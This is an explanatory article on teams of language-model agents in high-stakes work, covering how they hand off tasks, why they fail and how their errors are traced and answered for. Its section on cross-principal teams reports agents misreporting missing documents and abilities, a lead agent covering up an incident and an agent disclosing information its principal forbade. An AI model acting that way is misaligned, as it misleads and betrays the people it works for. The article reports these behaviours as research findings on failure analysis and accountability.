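# Teams of language-model agents in high-stakes work: how they coordinate, and how their errors are traced and answered for

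## What a team of agents is, and what it means to trace and answer for its errors

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work together on one task by exchanging messages or files. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually has its own part of the job, such as planning, searching, writing or checking. Developers have built such teams to write software, research questions on the web, assess loan applications and work through medical cases.

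An organisation such as a hospital, bank or law firm will want to know whether several agents do the job better than one. It also needs to know what evidence it would have after a mistake, when it must explain what went wrong, at which point in the work, and who must answer for it. Explaining this is harder with a team, partly because of how the agents work together.

### Agents and handoffs

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and tools. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the loop roughly as follows. Someone sets a task, and the agent makes a plan, uses a tool such as a web search or database query, looks at the result and adjusts. It repeats this until it finishes or reaches a stopping point, such as a pause for human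 review. An agent's role is the job its instructions give it, together with the tools for that job. Two agents with different roles can run on the same underlying model.

It isn't obvious where one agent ends and two begin. If a model drafts a letter, rereads it and fixes a mistake, does that make a team? Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, say no, because everything happens in a single loop with a single history. They treat the history as a growing list. At each step *t* the agent picks an action on the basis of its history so far, gets an observation back, and adds the pair to the list:

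history(t+1) = history(t) + [action(t), observation(t)]

Each agent in a team has its own list, and can use only as much of it as the model can take in at once. The other agents see only what it sends them. The handoff, where one agent's output becomes another's input, is therefore the place to watch. If the sender leaves out a detail, the receiver has to do without it unless it has both the tools and a reason to look it up.

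### Ways of dividing the work

The simplest arrangement is a fixed sequence, in which each agent passes its work to the next. In one of Anthropic's examples, a company automates its data analysis. A scoping agent works out what kind of analysis a request needs, a data engineering agent extracts and cleans the data, and an analysis agent runs the statistics. The result then goes out automatically or waits for a senior data scientist. Anthropic recommends sequences for tasks like compliance checks, because people can map out all the stages in advance and examine them one by one, but warns against them where the work may need to return to an earlier stage.

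Other teams have an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The workers can run in parallel, and in the pure form they exchange messages only with the orchestrator. In Anthropic's example of a marketing campaign, a "director" agent briefs agents for market research, design, copywriting and media planning, then settles any conflicts between their proposals. A worker can have workers of its own, and the agent at the top may then have no record of that further delegation. This keeps the top agent's job manageable, but it also means that nobody can reconstruct the run from that agent's history alone.

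Agents can also talk as equals, with no leader. Each can message every other, usually over several rounds of debate, until they agree or run out of rounds. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (steering the work), and in a dialogue among equals the same messages do both. An investigator may find no single message that shows when the group settled on a wrong answer.

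In some teams, the agents work alone without communicating, and their answers are merged at the end. The merging can be done by a vote or, in the version Kim and colleagues tested, by joining the outputs together without comparing them. Agents that work separately can still share a source of error. Anthropic describes a lender whose credit-risk, market-risk and operational-risk agents work on a loan application at the same time, all using material collected by one data agent. If that agent collects the wrong accounts, the three risk assessments can agree and all be wrong.

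Real systems mix these patterns. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that typical orchestrators complete work but do not check it. In their example, which they say is schematic and does not describe a particular product, one program treats a job as finished when the word "COMPLETE" appears in the output, no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed twice. A second program accepts any report containing the text "tests: pass", whether or not anyone ran a test.

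A checker is an agent or person assigned to find errors in someone else's output. Some evidence suggests that the assignment itself matters. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a study of cancer-treatment guidelines, two models auditing in succession found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, including some that human reviewers had missed. Without an explicit instruction to audit, models tended to pass earlier errors along, and in one case copied an invalid clinical-trial number from the source publication.

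### A discharge letter

In an invented case, a 79-year-old woman is going home after two weeks in hospital. She takes a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, so the right dose depends on how fast her kidneys filter. When she arrived, her estimated filtration rate was 62, high enough for the standard dose. Her kidneys have worsened since then, and yesterday her estimated rate was 28.

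Three agents prepare her discharge letter in a fixed sequence. The records agent searches her file for a kidney test and copies the 62 but not its date. The dosing agent looks up the hospital's dosing table and correctly works out the dose for a patient with a rate of 62. The checking agent, told to find errors, recalculates the dose from the number in the draft, gets the same answer and approves the letter. A doctor with nineteen other letters waiting signs it. The patient's family doctor continues the prescription, and five weeks later she is back in hospital with a serious bleed.

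What went wrong? Where? And who answers for it?

Clinicians currently assemble discharge letters by hand from records that are about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a London hospital group, so automating the work is tempting. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of letters in April 2025 without knowing which letter in each pair came from a doctor and which from a language model. They rated the two about equally correct, but both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Doctors also make dosing mistakes without AI. Earlier studies cited in *Adherence with Dosing Guideline in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* found doses that were too high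 in 25–88% of discharge prescriptions.

A workflow like this is high-stakes because the person harmed did not choose to use the agents, and because a professional in the chain owes that person a duty, whatever tools the professional used. Its errors can also take longer to surface. When a coding agent breaks a program, a failed test may reveal it within seconds, but the bleed came five weeks later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes two scenarios with such delays. In one, a bank customer follows a chatbot's mortgage guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable; the complaint reaches the compliance team months after the launch. In the other, a health system notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results several months after it introduced a note-writing assistant. Investigators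 then need to know which version of the model was running, with which instructions, and who approved it. That information may be scattered across configuration files and email threads.

### Reconstructing, blaming, answering

People often confuse three questions about the letter: whether anyone can reconstruct the run, which step caused the failure, and who has to explain the failure and bear the consequences.

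Traceability is the ability to work out from the stored record of a run, the trace, how a result came about. A long trace doesn't guarantee it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that notes a database call but leaves out the query and the data that came back. They also prove that if the record format omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the agents followed the rule, however many events the record contains. Suppose the hospital requires every dose to be based on a kidney test less than 48 hours old. If the trace stores test values without dates, whether the letter complied is undecidable from the trace.

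Someone also has to join up the agents' separate histories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this to whoever operates the orchestration layer, including where the agents belong to different organisations. Even a well-joined trace shows an investigator only how the pieces relate. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, separates this from whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the next step. Azarang is writing about software releases, but the distinction also applies to the letter, because even if an investigator traced the dose perfectly back to the 62, a two-week-old test would still have been a poor reason to prescribe it.

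Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step that caused the failed result. Suppose the hospital's trace is complete, including the dates. The letter would have been right if the records agent had copied yesterday's test, if the dosing agent had asked how old the number was, or if the checking agent had opened the laboratory results. Each of these omissions passes the usual "but for" test of causation. Researchers who automate this search look for a decisive error, one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, and here there seem to be at least three candidates. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discusses the same difficulty in human organisations. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he explains that showing somebody was *a* cause is an empirical matter, while singling them out as *the* cause usually also takes a judgement about what we expected of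 them. People can therefore read the same trace and still disagree. Somebody who thinks the checker's whole purpose was to catch stale numbers will blame the checker, while somebody who thinks that copying a test result includes copying its date will blame the records agent.

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. For a hospital, the forum might be a court, a health inspectorate or a medical disciplinary tribunal, each with its own standards. Bovens argues that if consequences aren't possible, the actor is only providing information. He also argues that transparency is not enough. A hospital could publish every trace and still not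 be accountable if no particular body had the job of examining them.

So a hospital can have attribution without accountability. Suppose its investigators agree that the records agent was at fault, rewrite its instructions and close the file. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but a tribunal can't fine it or strike it off, and Bovens defines the actor in accountability as a person or an organisation. Nobody has answered for the bleed unless some forum calls a person or an organisation to account for it.

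Conversely, courts can hold an organisation liable as a single body without first working out which employee did what, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes corporate law as a model for groups of AI agents for roughly this reason. Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but much of this disagreement is over what "accountable" means. They define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility, which requires records. A court can make a hospital pay without them. But Bovens also requires the actor to explain itself, and a hospital with no usable trace can offer its patient money and an apology but little explanation.

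### Many hands

Holding the hospital liable leaves open whether any individual should answer as well. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. Punishing individuals can be unfair to people who couldn't have prevented the outcome, but punishing only the organisation treats the careless and the careful alike.

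According to Bovens, a forum can hold accountable the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that individual did. He thinks the last approach is morally the most adequate. Disciplinary tribunals treat doctors this way, and of the four approaches it depends most on a good trace.

The agents in a team do part of the work but can't be held responsible for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator that has nominal authority over the other agents but little access to their reasoning, while each of those agents controls its own step without the wider context. When an error occurs in medical work, for example, the easiest person to find is then the doctor who signed off. The paper borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held liable for a failure they could not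 have prevented.

To assess the doctor's position, Romanchuk and Bondar would compare two rates: G, at which the system produces decisions that need approval, and H, at which a person can properly verify them. If a proper check takes ten minutes, H is six letters an hour. If the agents produce twenty an hour, the doctor still has the authority to sign but no longer has the capacity to understand what she is signing. When nobody has both, Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a responsibility vacuum. The approval log looks the same whether or not she had that capacity. They also argue that extra automated checks make matters worse, because a reviewer short of time will see that a letter is marked "checked" and skip the patient's file. Their argument rests on assumptions and has no measurements behind it. It requires that each decision needs its own signature and that nobody is responsible for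 the batch as a whole, which closely matches the case of one doctor with twenty letters on her screen.

Thompson is less willing to excuse individuals. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it wasn't negligent, and a manager can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were likely. Including old test results in discharge letters is surely a mistake of that kind. He would also consider the responsibility of the people who designed the process, not just those who handled the letter. And he would appoint someone in advance to watch for structural faults and get them fixed. That person would need enough independence to complain and enough inside knowledge to know what to complain about, though he admits that these requirements conflict. In the invented hospital, nobody has that job. A vendor wrote the checking agent's instructions, a clinical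 committee approved the rollout, and the IT department decided that the agent didn't need access to the laboratory system.

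## MetaGPT and ChatDev: software teams with job titles, and why they failed

In the summer of 2023, two research groups built MetaGPT and ChatDev, teams of agents modelled on software companies, with job titles such as architect, programmer and tester. A user described a program in a sentence, and the agents planned, wrote and tested it. Both systems ran on models that are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But their designers disagreed about how agents should hand work to each other, and that disagreement still matters. An influential study of why agent teams go wrong later examined failed runs from both systems.

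### MetaGPT: agents that pass documents

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) compares agents that chat freely to people playing the whispering game, in which a message changes a little with each player. To avoid this, each agent in the system must fill in a standard document, and the next agent works from it.

The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, with goals, user stories and a survey of competing products. The architect turns this document into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, plus a diagram of which part calls which. The project manager splits the files into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the tester writes tests for it.

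The agents post these documents to a shared message pool instead of sending them to each other. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once they have all arrived. An engineer can therefore look up the original requirements as well as the architect's version of them. In the discharge letter example, a shared pool would let the dosing agent open the laboratory report instead of relying on the number the records agent had copied.

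The paper follows one small program from request to result, and the program's purpose changes along the way. The user asks for a Python program for drawing images. The requirements document instead describes a colour meter, which should show the colour values of whatever is under the mouse. The architect picks a library that can read pixels from the screen, lists four files and, under the heading for anything unclear, writes that the requirement is clear. The one code file the paper prints opens an ordinary colour-selection window. The tester writes two tests, one to check that the starting colour is black and one to check that the program can return a colour it has just stored. Neither reads a colour from the screen. In the printed version, a comment mark also disables the line that would load the engineer's code, so both tests would stop with an error.

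Somebody most likely pasted together documents from two different runs, since the diagrams in the same example are labelled "Drawing App". Still, anyone who reads the documents can spot the mismatch within a minute, which is one reason to make agents write documents. The documents don't show whether the product manager misread the request or received a different one. To find out, an investigator would need the stored input to the product manager's step as well as its output.

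On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, MetaGPT solved 85.9% at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compare this with 67% for GPT-4 alone, a figure from OpenAI's own report. When they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the wording of the prompt and how they extracted the code from its reply. They also report that letting the engineer agent run its code and fix the errors added 4.2 percentage points. Without that ability, MetaGPT would have scored just under 82%, close to the highest average they measured for GPT-4 alone. The comparison is rough because the versions of GPT-4 may differ, but on problems this short, most of the benefit seems to have come from running the code rather than from organizing the agents as a company.

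The results on larger programs look better for MetaGPT. On seven tasks, including a snake game and a tool for processing spreadsheets, it averaged 3.75 on a scale from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), against 2.25 for ChatDev. A person had to make an average of 0.83 corrections per program, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev.

Hong and colleagues then removed roles to see what each contributed. An engineer working alone scored 1.0, the lowest possible grade, and its programs needed ten corrections. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0. With an architect and a project manager as well, the score reached 4.0 and the corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. These differences are large, but they come from two tasks. Each added role also brings a written plan, which could itself explain the improvement. The experiment didn't test a single agent told to write the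 requirements and the design before coding, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the additional agents or from the planning.

The paper states that the human engineers who use the system are responsible for the outcome. It also lists, as an unsolved difficulty, that users struggle to interrupt an agent or restart it from a chosen point. Engineers are therefore responsible for code they can't easily step in to correct while the agents are producing it.

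### ChatDev: agents that talk in pairs

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relies on conversation instead. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, then into smaller subtasks, and assigns each subtask to two agents. One agent, the instructor, gives instructions, and the other, the assistant, responds with a proposal or code. They continue until they agree, until two revisions have left the code unchanged, or until they reach ten rounds.

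The paper's example is Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. In the design phase, agents with titles such as chief executive and chief technology officer discuss matters like who will use the program and what the screen should look like. The programmer writes a first version, and in a second conversation the agents fill in the parts left blank. A reviewer reads the code without running it and asks for changes. A tester then runs the program and passes any error messages back to the programmer.

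Across all the programs, the reviewers' most common complaint, at about 35% of the total, was that the programmer had named a function but never written it. In Gomoku, for example, the function for detecting five in a row might be empty. During testing, nearly half of the errors came from a missing software module.

Each phase passes only its agreed solution to the next, without the conversation behind it, because the models of the time could take in only a limited history and the system's designers wanted each agent to concentrate on its own task. If the design agents had argued about whether six in a row also wins, the programmer would see only their decision, even though it needed their reasons too. An investigator with the full trace could find those reasons later.

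In ChatDev, the instructor normally gives an instruction and the assistant answers it. Qian and colleagues noticed that assistants tended to invent something when an instruction was vague, so they told the assistant to ask for details first, such as the exact name of a software library. The instructor supplies the detail, and the two repeat this as often as necessary before the assistant answers. The paper calls this "communicative dehallucination".

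This rule might have saved the patient with the discharge letter if it had led the dosing agent to ask when the laboratory measured the kidney function of 62. But an agent will only ask about a gap it detects, and a value of 62 looks complete even without a date.

To measure the results, the researchers had ChatDev write programs from a collection of 1,200 short descriptions, using GPT-3.5. They multiplied three numbers into one quality score:

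quality = completeness × executability × consistency = 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80 ≈ 0.40

Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholders left in the code, and executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency is a computed similarity between the description and the code. MetaGPT scored 0.15 on the same measure, and GPT-Engineer, a single agent, scored 0.14. A Gomoku game that never recognises a winner could still score well, because none of the three numbers depends on anybody playing it. But when people compared the programs in pairs, they also preferred ChatDev's to MetaGPT's in 88% of cases.

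Removing the ask-back rule lowered the quality score from 0.40 to 0.31. Removing the roles lowered it more, to 0.22, and reduced the share of programs that ran from 88% to 58%. This is weaker evidence for job titles than it appears, because the roles also contained part of the specification. Qian and colleagues looked at the dialogues and found that a programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built one, while a programmer with no role wrote a program that users had to operate by typing commands. A single agent with the same preference in its instructions might also have built a graphical interface.

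In their stage-by-stage results, the conversations between the end of coding and the end of testing raised the share of programs that ran from 74% to 88%. They also left more programs unfinished, as the share without placeholders fell from 62.5% to 56%.

The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers each report that their own system beat the other by a wide margin. Both results could be accurate, because the papers used different tasks and measures, and MetaGPT's main results come from GPT-4 while ChatDev's come from GPT-3.5. ChatDev also used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the single agent it beat, and comparisons using equal numbers of tokens came only later.

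MetaGPT and ChatDev were both built for writing software. AutoGen, which Microsoft released the same year, was a general toolkit for conversations between agents. A developer defines the agents, which can be models, ordinary programs or people, and sets the rules for who talks to whom. One common arrangement pairs an assistant that writes code with a partner that only runs it. A version of the toolkit continues under the name AG2.

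### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2. Expert annotators read about 150 traces without a preset list of failures, naming each problem as they found it and merging and splitting the names as they went. Three of them then independently labelled a few traces at a time, discussed their differences and revised the definitions until they agreed, which took 15 traces. The researchers call the resulting list of 14 failure modes MAST.

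They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who ticked almost nothing would agree nearly all the time. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

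That is high, but the annotators had just spent hours settling the definitions together. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives a better idea of what a bank or hospital could expect from reviewers it had trained itself. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised and then sorted failures into only four categories derived from MAST. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62.

Cemri and colleagues used a model, OpenAI's o1, to label the full collection of 1,642 traces. Its kappa against the human experts was 0.77. Model annotators also miss failures. In *MASIF* (2026), which takes most of its traces from the same collection, two people audited 45 traces annotated by a much newer model and found 21 more failures.

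The fourteen modes fall into three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures the model labelled, and one run can contain several failures.

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring a requirement of the task; stepping outside the assigned role; repeating finished steps; losing earlier parts of the conversation; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
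| Checking | 23.5% | Ending too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

ChatDev's attempts at a chess game illustrate two of the groups. The request specified standard chess notation for the moves, such as "Qd4", but ChatDev produced a game in which players had to type board coordinates. Cemri and colleagues count this as a system design failure. The checking failure was a chess program that passed its review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

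Their example of misalignment comes from a team of agents that operates everyday apps. A phone agent needed to log in and knew what form the username had to take, but the supervisor agent gave it one in the wrong form. The phone agent didn't mention the problem and the supervisor didn't ask, so the login kept failing until the whole task failed.

With this list, an investigator could apply three labels to the discharge letter: the records agent withheld information (the date of the test), the dosing agent didn't ask for clarification, and the checking agent checked too little. The labels give the hospital a clearer description of what went wrong, but they don't help it decide which of the three agents to hold responsible. That is a separate problem with its own datasets and methods.

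*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group of failures with a place for a check: the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the joint work is finished. In the invented hospital, the easiest check to add would have been a rule that every test result must include its date when one agent hands it to another.

The shares are less reliable than the list of failure modes. For a smaller set of 210 traces, the paper gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, close to the shares for the larger set. But the shares depend on which systems the collection includes. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same fourteen modes to newer failed runs and found a different mix on different benchmarks. It also points out that several of the misalignment failures can occur only if the agents communicate.

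Much of what is labeled misalignment between agents in the middle group is trouble with tools and message formats, or is too ambiguous to classify. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined traces with a misalignment label and looked for cases where one agent had clearly misjudged what another knew, believed or intended. They excluded 258 traces from AG2 because the second "agent" there only ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge. Of the 242 traces they coded from other systems, 39 contained such a case.

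### What the list leaves out

Cemri and colleagues built their list, MAST, from benchmark tasks, which have known answers and end in visible success or failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures of working systems from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs, and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of these failures were of types with no counterpart in MAST. But MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, so a hospital would probably want both lists.

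For high-stakes work, unnoticed failures are the more worrying gap. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies incidents in a working agent system where no task visibly failed, every automatic detector reported normal operation, and people found the problem hours or months later. The discharge letter is a similar case, because a benchmark that measured only whether the team had delivered an approved letter would have recorded a success.

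Some researchers who built on this work have concluded that a general list of failures is of limited use. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) uses a program to read one system's traces and derive a list of failure types for it, covering the whole system, each role and the subject matter. For a hospital, a result without a date could be its own named failure, and the monitoring software would look for it in every letter. But the method needs traces from that system first, so it can't help much with the earliest patients.

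### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev without changing the underlying model or the users' requests. They tested the repairs on 32 programming tasks, of which the original ChatDev got 8 right.

The researchers first rewrote the roles. Junior agents had ended discussions before dealing with all the requirements, so now only the senior agent in a conversation could close it. The researchers also gave the checking roles more specific instructions. ChatDev then got 11 tasks right. The second repair replaced the single round of review with a loop. The code could go back for changes, up to a fixed limit, until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it met the reviewers' points. This version got 13 tasks right.

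The better of the two repairs raised the success rate from 25% to about 41%, or five more programs out of 32. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the repaired team still failed at most of its tasks. The result is encouraging because rewriting a few instructions takes almost no work, but it is weak evidence of how much good design helps.

### Would better models have been enough?

Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone won't eliminate these failures. They compare agent teams to human organisations, which can fail because they are badly structured even when everyone in them is capable. Their main evidence is the ChatDev experiment, in which changing the design while keeping the same model improved the results.

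That experiment shows that design matters for a given model, but it can't show how many failures would remain if the design stayed the same and the model improved. MetaGPT's designers kept the design and changed the model on five tasks. The agent team scored 2.8 out of 4 for working programs with GPT-3.5, 3.8 with GPT-4, and 1.4 with Deepseek Coder 33B, an open model.

The way MAST groups failures also biases its account of what causes them. The most common of its fourteen failures, repeating a finished step, is listed under "system design". A developer could prevent it with a better program around the agents, but a model that kept track of its own work wouldn't repeat the step in the first place. Classifying it as a design failure assumes what the experiment was supposed to find out. *MAADBench* (2026) adds two groups, one of them for agents that reason badly or get distracted, because the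 original three had no place for an individual agent's lack of ability.

Weak models almost certainly caused some early failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. With a small open model, about 53% of its errors on one exam-style benchmark came from bad formatting, which left the team with no final answer. These errors had little to do with the team's structure or reasoning. A stronger model would make them less often, and a few lines of ordinary code that rejected badly formatted lists would also reduce them.

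Failing to ask and failing to check are the failures that matter most in the discharge letter, and the best evidence on them comes from a study that used much newer models.

### Agents that work for different people

Coding tools have largely moved away from imitating a software company. In tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, one main agent usually manages the whole task and writes and runs the code itself. It can give a helper agent a limited job, such as searching a large codebase or reviewing a change. This is the orchestrator arrangement again, with far fewer handoffs than MetaGPT had.

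Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, used the same three tools for a different purpose. MetaGPT's agents all worked for one user, but in this study each agent acts for its own principal, the person or organisation it represents, and has documents, passwords and instructions that the others can't see. The agents can reach each other only by message. Their principals sometimes want the same thing, as when several specialists help with one legal memo, and are sometimes on opposite sides of a negotiation. From more than 2,500 runs, the researchers derived 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using the other agents, keeping facts and records consistent, verifying what others say, and conduct towards one's own principal.

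Many agents never contacted anyone. In one legal task, the lead agent had to write a memo about conflicting market-share figures. It contacted none of its three colleagues and wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although its directory listed the agent that had it. A grader still gave the memo 0.75 out of 1. Whether a lead agent contacted colleagues depended mostly on the wording of the task. If the task mentioned that a colleague held a document, the agent asked for it. Otherwise, it often wrote without the document.

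An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities. One team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one of its agents could reach the web. That agent tried its built-in tool twice, was refused both times and told the others that it had no access, so the team failed. In another run, a different agent in the same position used a command-line tool instead and found the right answer. In a third team nobody had access, and two agents congratulated each other on reaching that conclusion through independent checks. They happened to be right, but they could have had the same exchange if one of them had overlooked a way to reach the web.

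No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, and they caught contradictions, but catching one often changed nothing. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent worked out which machine the attacker had used and objected that the lead agent had isolated a different one. The lead, which had private instructions to cover up the real story, refused to change its decision. The analyst then filed a report that named the right machine in the text but the wrong one in the field for the isolated host. Someone who later searched the records by that field would find the wrong machine.

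The models in this study were years newer than those behind ChatDev, so the conjecture that better models won't be enough holds up fairly well for checking. Checks did happen when the rules of the scenario forced them, for example when a program compared two results and rejected a mismatch. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automatic tagging of the runs and ran each tool with models that suited it, so they claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. They also looked at what agents check on their own initiative, so an explicit instruction to audit, like the one in the cancer-guideline study, might help here too.

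Scores for the finished work did not reflect much of this. In a dispute over a service contract, the customer's agent and the vendor's agent both filed a $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. Before settling, the vendor's agent had told the customer what caused the outage, which its principal had forbidden it to disclose. The vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. A company that reviewed only the settlement would not learn that its agent had disclosed confidential information.

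When agents work for different principals, it is also harder to establish afterwards what one of them did wrong. An agent that reports a document as unavailable may have failed to look for it, or may be hiding it on its principal's behalf, and the message is the same in both cases. Shekkizhar and colleagues could tell which had happened because they had built every agent's environment and kept all the logs. A law firm that received such a message from the other side's agent would have only its own agent's logs.

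## Anthropic's research system: parallel agents and what they cost

In June 2025, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes the team of agents behind Research, a feature of its Claude chatbot that searches the web and a user's connected files and then writes a report. Anthropic runs all these agents and can log everything they do, so its investigators don't have the law firm's problem of seeing only one side's records. Anthropic reported that the team did far better than a single agent and used far more computing. Researchers have since disputed how much of the improvement came from having a team rather than from the extra computing.

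### From question to report

A lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off anything beyond the model's context window, the 200,000 tokens of text it can take in at once. The lead then starts several subagents in parallel, usually three to five, and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent runs its own searches, judges the results, searches again where it finds gaps, and returns a summary of its findings. The lead combines these findings and decides whether to start another round. When the lead has enough, a citation agent uses the report and the collected documents to work out where the citations belong.

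Anthropic gives the example of a request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This takes dozens of searches, which are almost independent of one another. A team of agents found the answers by dividing up the searches, while a single agent worked slowly through them one at a time and failed to find the answers.

Delegation caused much of the early trouble. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. Others gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then wrote rules for delegation into the lead's instructions. Finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might take two to four subagents, and complex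 research might take more than ten. The lead must also give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

These assignments are handoffs, and an organisation would benefit from storing them. If two subagents did the same work and no subagent covered a third topic, an investigator could use the stored assignments to tell whether the lead had divided the work badly or a subagent had not followed its assignment.

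### Why separate contexts help and hurt

Searching produces a lot of useless text. A single agent keeps that text in its context, and models tend to work less well as the context fills up. A subagent can read fifty pages and pass on a paragraph. Separate contexts also make the searches less dependent on each other, so one bad early guess doesn't misdirect the whole investigation. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, gives a smaller example from customer support. Looking up an order can add more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to the conversation, while the agent diagnosing a fault needs only 50 to 100 of them.

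The separation does harm when the parts of a task depend on each other. In the 2025 system, the lead can't redirect its subagents while it waits for them to finish, and they can't coordinate among themselves. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which one subagent checks security and another checks the program's architecture. If the security agent finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture, the finding has to go through the lead, which must first recognise that it matters to the other agent. Important details are often lost after several such handoffs. In 2025, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams, partly because it has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

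The discharge letter is more like the code review than the list of board members, because its subtasks depend on each other. The age of the kidney test matters because the patient takes a blood thinner. A records agent that fetches test results without knowing about the drug has little reason to check how old they are.

### What the numbers measure

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative improvement, for example from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95, but Anthropic doesn't give the team's score or the single agent's. Anthropic says its teams do especially well on questions that split into independent directions, so the result depends heavily on how many such questions the test contained.

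The team was also more expensive. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. The later guide gives a range of 3 to 10 times as many as a single agent for equivalent tasks. If the internal test resembled ordinary use, the team that outperformed the single agent also used several times as many tokens.

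Anthropic also looked at what predicts success on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance, meaning that token counts alone could predict most of the differences in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%. The strong link with token use isn't very surprising on a benchmark that rewards persistent searching, and it may not hold for a task like checking a drug dose.

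Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they let a system use enough tokens. It argues that a single agent can't simply use that many tokens itself, because it eventually runs out of context, while each subagent starts with a fresh context window. Whether a team helps therefore depends partly on how well one agent can use many tokens, and that has changed as models have improved. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting the later model Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. That is a small gain on a benchmark that ought to suit a team, but the 90.2% figure came from a different test, so the two figures don't show how fast the advantage has shrunk.

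### What the engineers could trace

Users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, and at first the engineers couldn't see why. The agents might have searched for the wrong words, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool, and the user would see the same incomplete report in each case. After the engineers added full tracing to the live system, they could tell these causes apart and fix them systematically. Anthropic doesn't report how often each one occurred.

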